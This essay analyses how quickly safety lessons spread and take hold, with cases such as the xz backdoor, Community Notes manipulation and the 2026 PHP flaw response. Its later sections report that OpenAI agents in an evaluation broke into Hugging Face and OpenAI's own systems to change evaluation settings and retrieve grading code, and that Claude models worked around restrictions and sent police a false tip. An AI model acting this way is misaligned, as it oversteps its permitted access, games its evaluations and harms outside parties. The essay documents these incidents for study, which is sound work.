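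The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, though by less than the first study suggested. Ontario's experience suggests that a government can get a document into a hundred hospitals within months without changing much of what happens in the operating room. Hospitals can report that they have finished the adoption stage of the response chain when they have hardly started it. An AI company that says it has adopted a framework may be in the same position.

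### What AI companies have copied from one another

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and control catastrophic risks. Any company could read the others' frameworks and borrow the best parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

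They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score just by copying practices that other AI companies had written down. It would gain 36 of the 82 points between the median and full marks, or 44% of the gap. No AI company had yet written down a practice that would earn the remaining points, although other industries might have one.

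Governance has the largest gap between the median and the peer ceiling. It should also be the easiest gap to close, since appointing a senior risk officer requires no scientific advance. Yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can hardly be unaware of what others do, but they may not want a risk officer with the authority to delay a product.

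Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Someone who rejects aviation and nuclear power as models for AI would choose different criteria. The frameworks may also have changed since the assessment.

Some earlier changes weakened the frameworks, often without a clear explanation. Several companies also judge their own models' risk relative to what competitors have released. If one company lowers its standard, the others can follow, so shared practice can get worse as well as better. The law may add to this problem. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will".

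### Good advice that too few people follow

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers combine ready-made hacking software, much of it written for security testing, with cheap AI models. The agency said established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new. A typical one is a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes.

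This strongly supports the view that slow adoption, rather than lack of knowledge, delays protection. But it is the judgement of an agency that writes much of the advice in question, and the agency gave no count of cases. "Can prevent" is also a generous standard, because an organisation may know that it should replace an old system but lack the money or staff to do so.

A week later, test results suggested that good practice has limits. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many recommended defences and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra as $168.

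The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The two findings are compatible because the November statement covered attacks that criminals and others had carried out so far, while the test examined what the strongest models can do without safeguards. Existing advice is still worth following, but it may not be enough for long.

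### When advice expires

If advice stays valid for *V* months after somebody learns the lesson behind it, and takes *D* months to write and adopt, it protects its users for *V* − *D* months, or not at all if *D* is larger. For example, advice that stays valid for 12 months and takes 9 to write and adopt protects its users for 3 months. If it stays valid for only 6, it never protects anyone who takes the full 9 months.

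| Advice stays valid for | Protection if writing and adopting take 9 months | Protection if they take 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | None | 2 months |
| 3 months | None | None |

Cutting the delay from nine months to four increases the protection provided by advice that lasts two years by a third, and nearly triples the protection provided by advice that lasts one year. Speed therefore matters most for advice that will soon expire, unless it expires before anyone could realistically adopt it.

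People adopt advice at different times, which makes the result slightly less severe. Suppose that writing the advice takes three months and users then adopt it at an even pace over the next six. If the advice stays valid for six months from the start of writing, half of the users get some benefit, but the average across all users is only about three weeks of valid use.

AI's rapid progress shortens *V* for some advice. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC says cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are likely to be out of date, and it now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. The NCSC also expects freely available models to match the hacking ability of the two OpenAI models during 2027. An organisation that takes nine months to act on that warning may well be too late.

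Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time anyone used it. The test still separated the two newer models from the older one, but it can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

Some advice lasts much longer. "Keep a backup that the agent cannot delete" should hold however capable agents become, as long as the backup really is out of reach. A list of phrases that trick a particular model may be useless after its next update. Repositories could therefore separate lasting principles from details that expire, and put a review date on the details. Better still, they could attach an automatic test to each measure, like the replications that Wang and colleagues released, and run it whenever a new model comes out. Maintainers would then learn that advice had expired without guessing the date.

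### Copying the same mistake

Shared practice can also spread errors. In 2003 NIST published guidance that encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and regular changes, and companies and governments around the world adopted such rules. Many people made small, predictable changes to their old passwords. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that someone who knew a person's old password could guess the next one within five attempts for 17% of accounts. NIST dropped the advice on regular changes in 2017, seven years after that study.

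Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies each need a safeguard, and that any given safeguard has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. If every company designs its own, about ten will have a flawed one. If they all copy the same one, the average is still ten, but there is a 10% chance that all 100 share a flaw, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them.

Defenders of common practice reply that people find a shared error sooner and can correct it more easily. The pooling formula supports them. If a flawed safeguard fails once in ten years at each company, and people recognise the pattern at the third failure, 100 companies sharing the safeguard will recognise it after about 3.6 months on average, while ten companies would take three years. One correction can then reach all 100, whereas companies with their own designs would have to find and fix their flaws separately.

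The reply works well for accidents that happen one at a time and that people can trace to their cause, but badly against an attacker who strikes everyone in the same week. The password rules fell between the two. People could rarely trace a stolen account to a rule about changing passwords, so even with millions of users there was no recognisable pattern of failures, and it took a deliberate study to find the mistake.

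Common practice is therefore safer when somebody tests it as it spreads, and the Norwegian hospitals offer a way to do this. A repository could recommend a new safeguard to a random half of the companies willing to take part, and to the others three months later. Comparing failures in the two groups might reveal a useless or harmful measure before everyone depended on it. The second group would go without the safeguard for three months, which is a long time if the advice will be out of date in six. In that case, rerunning known incidents with and without the safeguard would be quicker.

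## Guarding shared knowledge against false reports and hostile participants

Companies that copy a flawed safeguard usually do so by accident. People can also deliberately add false or harmful material to shared knowledge, or add so much junk that the useful part is hard to find. An open project has to accept strangers, so it can't avoid these risks altogether, and every defence takes time, keeps out some honest people, or hides something from the public.

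### Four threats

| Threat | How it shows itself | What it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest noise | Scattered mistakes, which the reporter will usually help to correct | Diagnosis |
| Floods of worthless material | More plausible reports than anyone can check | The sorting of reports before diagnosis |
| Deliberate falsehood | Errors that all favour one side, often with many accounts in agreement | Diagnosis and warning |
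| Patient infiltration | Months of good work, sometimes with pressure to hand over control | Noticing, and later adoption |

Honest errors include the wrong numbers and dates that Wang and colleagues had to correct in incident records. Checking for them takes some time, but nobody is trying to stop them from being corrected.

Worthless reports can look real, as curl's maintainers found, which makes a flood of them more damaging. Delays grow even if only slightly more reports arrive than a team can check. If a team can check ten reports a day and twelve arrive, 60 are waiting after a month, and a new report waits six days to be checked. After three months, the wait is 18 days.

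A liar might try to hurt a competitor by inventing a failure, or might deny a real one. Investigators then waste time on a false cause, and readers who remember one false alarm may ignore the next warning.

An infiltrator does useful work until others stop checking it. Problems then take longer to notice, because the infiltrator may be the person who receives the bug reports. Infiltration can also make people wary of installing updates, which slows the adoption of genuine fixes.

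### The xz backdoor

xz is a program for compressing files, and almost every Linux system includes it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it in his own time. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send in small, harmless changes. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed, largely from public emails and code records.

In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar started complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. Another account, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens sympathized and suggested that he hand over part of the project. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, many people now think these accounts were sock puppets, fake identities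 that somebody created to pressure Collin. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Tan published a first release and had Google's automatic bug-finding service send its alerts about xz to Tan.

On 24 February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor that, on some Linux systems, would have let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, added the release to its development edition two days later. In early March, testing tools at Red Hat reported errors caused by the backdoor, but Tan published a misleading explanation and then a revised release.

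Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, and on 28 March he privately reported the problem to Debian and other Linux developers. Debian went back to an older version the same day, and Freund warned the public the next day. Tan had spent 28 months preparing the attack, and the backdoor had been available for 33 days.

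Openness made the end of this response very fast, because Freund, who did not work on xz, could inspect it and find the cause without asking permission. It did much less to prevent the attack. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an account of a public change in 2021, when a user with a name similar to Tan's replaced a function in another project with a less secure one and nobody noticed. The backdoor was harder still to spot, because Tan hid it inside test files that people cannot read as code. The script that activated it was in the packaged download but not in the public repository, so someone who read every line of the repository would have missed the script. Arch Linux, another version of Linux, responded by building xz from the public repository instead.

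The project also had too few people. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan, as co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval. Requiring two people to approve each change would have helped only if xz had a third person, because Tan was one of its two maintainers. The AI Incident Database, where one editor does much of the collecting, may be vulnerable to a similar attack, although a false entry is easier to reverse than software that people have installed.

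The case doesn't show whether open projects are safer than closed ones. Freund's discovery depended on luck, and nobody can count the infiltrations that remain hidden. An employee could also plant a backdoor in a company's closed software, and outsiders would have much less to inspect.

Slow adoption helped in this case, since the backdoored versions had mainly reached test editions of Linux, which few important servers use. If everyone had installed them within a day, Freund's warning would have come too late for most users. Organisations could wait a few weeks before installing ordinary updates and install urgent security fixes at once, but an attacker who controls a project can call any release urgent.

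### One person with a thousand accounts

A handful of accounts put pressure on Collin, but AI could let one person run thousands. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Software that looks for suspiciously similar accounts may miss them. After an AI failure, a swarm could pose as hundreds of independent users who all found the product harmless. Their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one opinion, for the same reason that copying limits the accuracy of a crowd.

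Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that one state-backed campaign has already adopted AI. The adoption coincided with a larger output of articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. But they find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect people working with AI to do so first. Small AI models that run on ordinary computers can cheaply write political messages for invented characters, but nobody has tested how well they work in a real coordinated campaign.

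The best-known measurement of AI persuasion in a forum comes from the University of Zurich. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers there secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes it. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments won awards three to six times as often as those of human users, but they decided not to publish it after users and Reddit objected. The result is also limited because people who post there have invited others to persuade them. Some of the AI comments claimed invented personal experiences, such as surviving sexual assault, so the result reflects both skill at arguing and a willingness to lie. It also concerns changing one person's mind rather than faking a majority.

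Large numbers of false accounts don't guarantee influence. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The 2025 paper argues that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. This forecast is plausible, but nobody has measured the effects it predicts.

### How Community Notes requires agreement

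Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is the largest test of whether a crowd can check claims quickly while some of its members cheat. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. It then splits every rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), into four parts:

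rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one camp likes a note, the last part accounts for most of the support, and the helpfulness score stays low. In the invented example below, the average and the raters' generosity add up to 0.4, and the two camps have viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5. A hundred people from the right and ten from the left rate each note.

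| | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Average of all ratings | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.1 |

A simple vote would approve both notes. X's main formula requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, so only Note A would appear.

The formula also marks down notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is equivalent to adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with 50 real ratings therefore needs an average helpfulness of about 0.47 to pass, and one with ten needs 0.76. This protects against flukes and small groups of cheats, but it also delays good notes. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main formula's other conditions, a third had high enough ratings but too few of them.

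### What the notes achieve, and how late

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a community note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way but never got one. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts it would have received without a note had already happened when the note appeared.

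This may help explain why studies seem to conflict. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that one research team first found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A note can work well on the post it appears under, but notes can still do little for the whole site if most come late or never.

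*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2025) reviews studies that put the average delay before a note appears at between 15 and about 24 hours. After 15 hours, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) cites an average of 26 hours. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours of voting.

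X published only 8.3% of the notes written up to January 2025 and 10.7% of those written between November 2025 and August 2026. Studies found that 83% to 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one. These figures overstate the failure because some of the unpublished notes were wrong or unnecessary.

### Notes written by AI

X has let outside AI programs propose notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that runs X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes a day had risen by 86% by September 2026. AI may not account for the whole increase, because in November 2025 X also introduced a second formula that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

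A single AI writer built by the company produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026 while using 22% of volunteers' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time. It saves volunteers' time by deleting notes that early ratings suggest will fail. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one. This is a real gain in coverage, but a mistake the program makes habitually could appear in a large share of all notes, and raters would have to catch it.

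An independent test gives a more mixed picture. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) had their own program submit 1,614 notes on X and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI notes more helpful on average. Yet X showed only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. One reason is that X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings.

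AI has made notes quicker to write, and choosing among them now holds the system back. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its ratings on eight measures are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already published, with some extra safeguards. On past data, this rule would have published 35,945 notes that X did not. For notes that X also published, it would have acted a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Under the rule, an attacker with one established account could have blocked 5.6% of targeted notes, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could have got 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

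Other research also suggests that the system is fragile. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, a minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down every helpful note, none of those notes appeared. Even with honest raters, the formula held back more than 40% of helpful notes under realistic conditions. These raters were simulated, and real dishonest raters may be less consistent. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, used X's public data to show that coordinated accounts could fake agreement between camps for some weak notes. X has since added protections.

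A similar system for AI incidents would need data on who usually disagrees with whom. A company's customers and its critics might serve as the two camps, but a test would be stronger evidence about a technical fault than their agreement. A day's delay would matter little for a danger that takes months to fix, but a great deal for a flaw that attackers try to exploit within minutes.

### What each defence costs

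| Defence | Works best against | Cost in speed | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible evidence | Noise, floods and false claims | The reporter needs time to build a test | Excludes people who can't build one, and may help attackers |
| Reputation | Floods | Newcomers wait | Favours insiders |
| Identity checks | Large numbers of false accounts | A delay before a person's first report | Deters people who need to stay anonymous |
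| Paid triage | Noise and floods | Reports queue for reviewers | Outsiders have to trust the reviewers |
| Published hashes | Later changes to a secret record | Almost none | The record stays secret for now |

When a report includes a test that anyone can rerun, the reporter's honesty hardly matters. But someone whose data an agent deleted may be unable to reproduce the deletion. An incident database could therefore start by checking the reports that include a working test, and still accept the others. Tests would not have stopped Tan, whose early changes did what they were supposed to do.

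X relies heavily on reputation. New volunteers have to rate other people's notes well before they can write any. An AI writer has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, and then gets a daily limit that depends on its record. Its hit rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of 65 AI accounts that started the trial, 32 went on to publish. This is a sensible way to control floods of notes, because writing bad ones lowers a writer's future limit. But an infiltrator will try to earn a good reputation, so contributors with strong records should get faster attention but still be checked.

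X also asks human contributors for a verified phone number and six months of activity. This makes attackers prepare well ahead, but it also delays an honest newcomer with an urgent warning. Even a quick identity check might have helped xz, because many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet. But a government's agents could probably supply more convincing histories.

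Publishing contributors' names can put honest people in danger. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that Meta keep the programme out of repressive countries until it can show that it protects contributors' privacy. Anonymity may also improve the work. One study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that contributors wrote more, and more neutrally, after the site stopped linking their notes to their public profiles. NASA's aviation reporting system offers a compromise by letting its analysts, but not readers, know who sent each report.

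Paid reviewers are slower than the AI models whose findings they check. Anthropic, which pays six outside firms to reproduce the software flaws its models report, says human review limits its pace. AI can help sort reports, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) mentions new tools from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Suppose that 5 of every 100 reports are real, and that a filter removes 90% of the junk but also 10% of the real reports. Reviewers would then have about 14 reports to read instead of 100, but would lose an average of one real report in every two batches. They could estimate this loss by checking a random sample of the rejected reports.

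Hashes, or digital fingerprints, are useful for records that would help attackers if they were public. Anthropic's list of flaws contains 7,349 hashes, which outsiders can use to check the descriptions of the flaws once those are public. An entry that Anthropic withdraws stays on the list, which makes it harder to drop embarrassing findings quietly. But the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the hash. This matters when two teams claim the same discovery. VulnCheck found several flaws whose patches seemed to be older than Anthropic's reports, perhaps because the maintainers had already found the flaws independently. Anthropic could establish reliable dates for future entries by sending each day's hashes to an independent archive, which would take almost no time and reveal nothing about the flaws.

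## Three responses of 2026, timed stage by stage

Three cases from 2026 show how long the different stages of a response take: a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police. The PHP response has the most precise timings, some to the minute.

### PHP: a known cause and no agreed repair

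About 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source language that builds web pages on the server. In 2024 the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers, arranged the first outside security audit in years. The audit lasted two months, and a limited budget confined it to the most critical code, according to the foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

A developer noticed the flaw that later caused the alarm while repairing a different problem that the auditors had found. If a web request used up its permitted memory at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker could use this, but nobody could work out how.

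The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the team then developed several competing repairs, each with a drawback. Some would break existing software, some might give attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and some required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. Work stopped and restarted for months. The team decided by consensus and feared shipping the wrong repair, and the few people who understood this part of the code had other duties.

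Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. The Foundation's own account describes repeated false starts. It seems more reliable because it calls the delay a "structural failure", and organisations don't usually criticise themselves that way.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, on 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack that let someone run code on a server without logging in. Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* statement. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. A related flaw also emerged, in which an error could leave PHP using memory from an earlier request.

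The repair now became the Foundation's top priority, and the fixed versions came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. (Willison's dates, which give 58 days, apparently start from Wiz's report.)

Even if the developer first noticed the problem on the last day of 2024, 588 days passed before Calif's report and 659 before the patch. So at least 89% of the wait for a patch came before anyone had demonstrated an attack. Halving the time between the report and the patch would have shortened the wait by only about 5%.

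Those 588 days count partly as diagnosis and partly as fixing, because the team knew the cause but not what an attacker could do with it. Without that knowledge, a repair that would break other people's software was hard to justify.

### Would more sharing have ended the stall?

Publishing the problem in 2024 might have attracted someone who could demonstrate the attack, but it would also have invited criminals to try when the team had no fix. Asking a few specialists privately would have been safer, but it might not have worked that early. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's view that the attack was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI models made it easier.

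By early 2026 such a request would have had a better chance of success. The project had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that year, but the PHP Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear. Specialists who already knew where to look might have recognized it some months sooner.

Changing how the team made decisions would probably have helped more. Consensus gives every member a veto, which can block a useful repair as easily as a useful warning. The PHP team is now moving towards majority decisions, and the Foundation told its users that it would bring repairs stuck on hard trade-offs to its leaders much sooner. Neither change requires sharing information with outsiders. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) puts more weight on the shortage of money and people. The Foundation partly agrees,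 since it says it could not have put several people on the repair full-time without its funding.

### Why the release came a day early

By October, close to 100 vendors were preparing for a joint release on the 22nd under an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set time. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) attributes the figure to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. An embargo lets hosting companies and distributors have repaired versions ready on release day, but each additional member might leak the news or, as in the unilateralist's curse, decide to release early.

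At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the reference numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. A user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was among those who posted them. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that this user wanted to alert people who update PHP on a four-week cycle, did not know about the embargo, and later apologised. Other users also leaked the news.

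Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies circulated, and the Foundation believes they helped others trying to build an attack. The PHP team told users to prepare and brought the release forward by a day. It did not publish the patch immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

The next table covers the last days, with times in UTC. These come from Krebs, Barnes, the Foundation and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which draws on a network of decoy servers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon on an attempt against Amazon's own decoys.

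| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | The security company Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night with an AI model |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys receive an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' numbers circulate online |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, starts to filter attacks |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions |
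| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise's decoys receive the first related scan |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Time set for the joint release |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited |
| 28 October, 05:14 | First successful attack on a GreyNoise decoy |

Chainguard's early release caused a dispute. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company released early because it had found the flaw with little effort, much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. He also said that he notified the group at once and that anyone could download the fixed versions. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only attempted attacks, and that nobody had consulted the PHP team. The Foundation added that attackers could now study the fix while every other user was still waiting for it.

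Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it. Amazon's evidence, published after the decision, gives Lorenc some support, because it shows that somebody outside the group had an attack to try four days before the patch. But that is a reason to bring the joint release forward for everyone. Chainguard gained about six hours for people who used its versions, but most PHP users did not use them. Chainguard may not have done much harm either. The first scan GreyNoise recorded came 56 minutes later, but the scanning tool carried the number of one of the flaws, which had been public since the previous afternoon.

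### How much damage followed

The warning helped somewhat even before there was a patch, because operators who heard it could take their websites offline. Several governments and companies such as Nintendo did so. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, puts the number of sites in the hundreds, while Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, writes of dozens that went down briefly. The shutdowns were themselves disruptive, and the operators of small or forgotten sites were unlikely to hear the warning in time.

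Real attacks were fewer than many people had feared. By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its decoys and two successes, both from one address. That ratio is a poor measure of the risk to an unpatched website, because an attempt can succeed only against a decoy that is vulnerable. The timing of the first success is more informative. It came more than six and a half days after the patch, although Greig's article warned that most attackers could build a working attack in under an hour with AI's help.

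Some attackers were more capable. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. Around the same time, SC Media UK summed up the general picture in its headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. All these accounts date from roughly the first ten days, and an intruder who planted a backdoor might not use it until much later.

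Adoption of the patch was far from complete. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 openly reported a version too old to receive the official patch. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get one. Some of those systems may still be protected by a filter like Cloudflare's or a fix from their Linux supplier, but these figures don't establish that most exposed systems were protected.

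Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that the embargo largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. He also thinks defenders were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The embargo's effect can be separated from luck by considering what would have happened if the maintainers had published the patch without telling anyone first. Distributors would have started packaging it that day, Cloudflare would have had no filter ready, and attackers could have compared the old code with the new. Skilled attackers would have gained most. Less skilled ones seem to have needed about a week in any case, and by then many sites would have had the patch. The embargo probably gave the biggest hosts a head start of a few days, but nobody has measured how many break-ins that prevented.

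Staying silent from the start would have been riskier. Chainguard found the flaw in one night, although it knew there was one to find. Whoever attacked Amazon's decoys had either found it too or stolen the details. OpenAI has since written a five-stage disclosure plan based on the episode, under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

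### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack a real company. On 19 July, by OpenAI's account, five agents also reached the company's own research computers, where they changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in the November newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

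METR, which tests AI models independently, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

Knowing why the agents broke in is useful because it affects the remedy. If they were trying to find out how they would be scored, any test with hidden scoring could lead to the same behavior, including tests that have nothing to do with hacking. A company that thought they were after the answers might just lock those away and consider the problem solved. Other developers can act on the finding without learning how the agents got in, so publishing it gave attackers very little help.

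METR's findings also came quickly, between two and six weeks after 19 July, whereas the results of PHP's 2024 audit did not appear until April 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair, since METR called its investigation brief and the PHP auditors had a whole language to examine.

More public sharing probably would not have sped up the first stages. In an intrusion like this, the attacked company can see that someone is in its systems, and the company running the test can see what its agents are doing. A direct line between them would combine that evidence sooner than any public database. The comparison below doesn't show how long each company took to notice the intrusion and tell the other, because those dates are missing.

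It is also hard to tell whether the published findings led to changes elsewhere. On 9 October, 82 days after the intrusion into OpenAI's research computers, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But it had just found problems of its own, which would have been reason enough. Anthropic may have looked for those problems partly because of METR's report, or the timing may be a coincidence.

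Without METR's investigation, other developers would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of its own failure. They would still have learned the main part of the warning, that agents in a test could attack a real company, but they would have had less reason to trust OpenAI's explanation.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The publicity may have contributed to the suit, though California might well have sued over a badly explained break-in too. A lawyer at another AI company could still take the case as a reason to publish less next time, which is the difficulty McGregor describes with incident reports in general.

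### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Also in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October. During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

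Noticing the pattern was almost certainly the slow part, although the two months also include reporting. The police had the tip but no reason to connect it with an AI company, and any other website that received one odd message would have had no reason to either. Only Anthropic could see all of these actions together, so a shared incident database could not have revealed the pattern until Anthropic had found it.

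Two months is not surprising if people check such records by hand. If one test session in 10,000 includes an action like this, and staff read 100 random sessions a day, they will find one every 100 days on average. A model that screens every session could flag the action the same day, but if it also raised a false alarm in one session out of 100, staff would have to read about 100 false alarms for each real case.

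If the agent under test had signed everything it sent with the company's name and a contact address, the police could have written to Anthropic in July. But such a label might remind the model that it is being tested and so change its behaviour. It also doesn't help if nobody reads the message, and this one was in the spam folder. Cutting test agents off from the live internet, as Anthropic has now done, prevents the problem more reliably but makes tests less realistic.

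If Anthropic had published nothing, the direct harm would have been about the same, because the tip had not misled anyone, but the police might never have learned where it came from. Publishing mainly helps other developers, who can search their own records for similar actions. There was no attacker whom publication could help, so Anthropic had no security reason to delay that warning, though it needed some time to investigate and contact the sites.

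### The stages side by side

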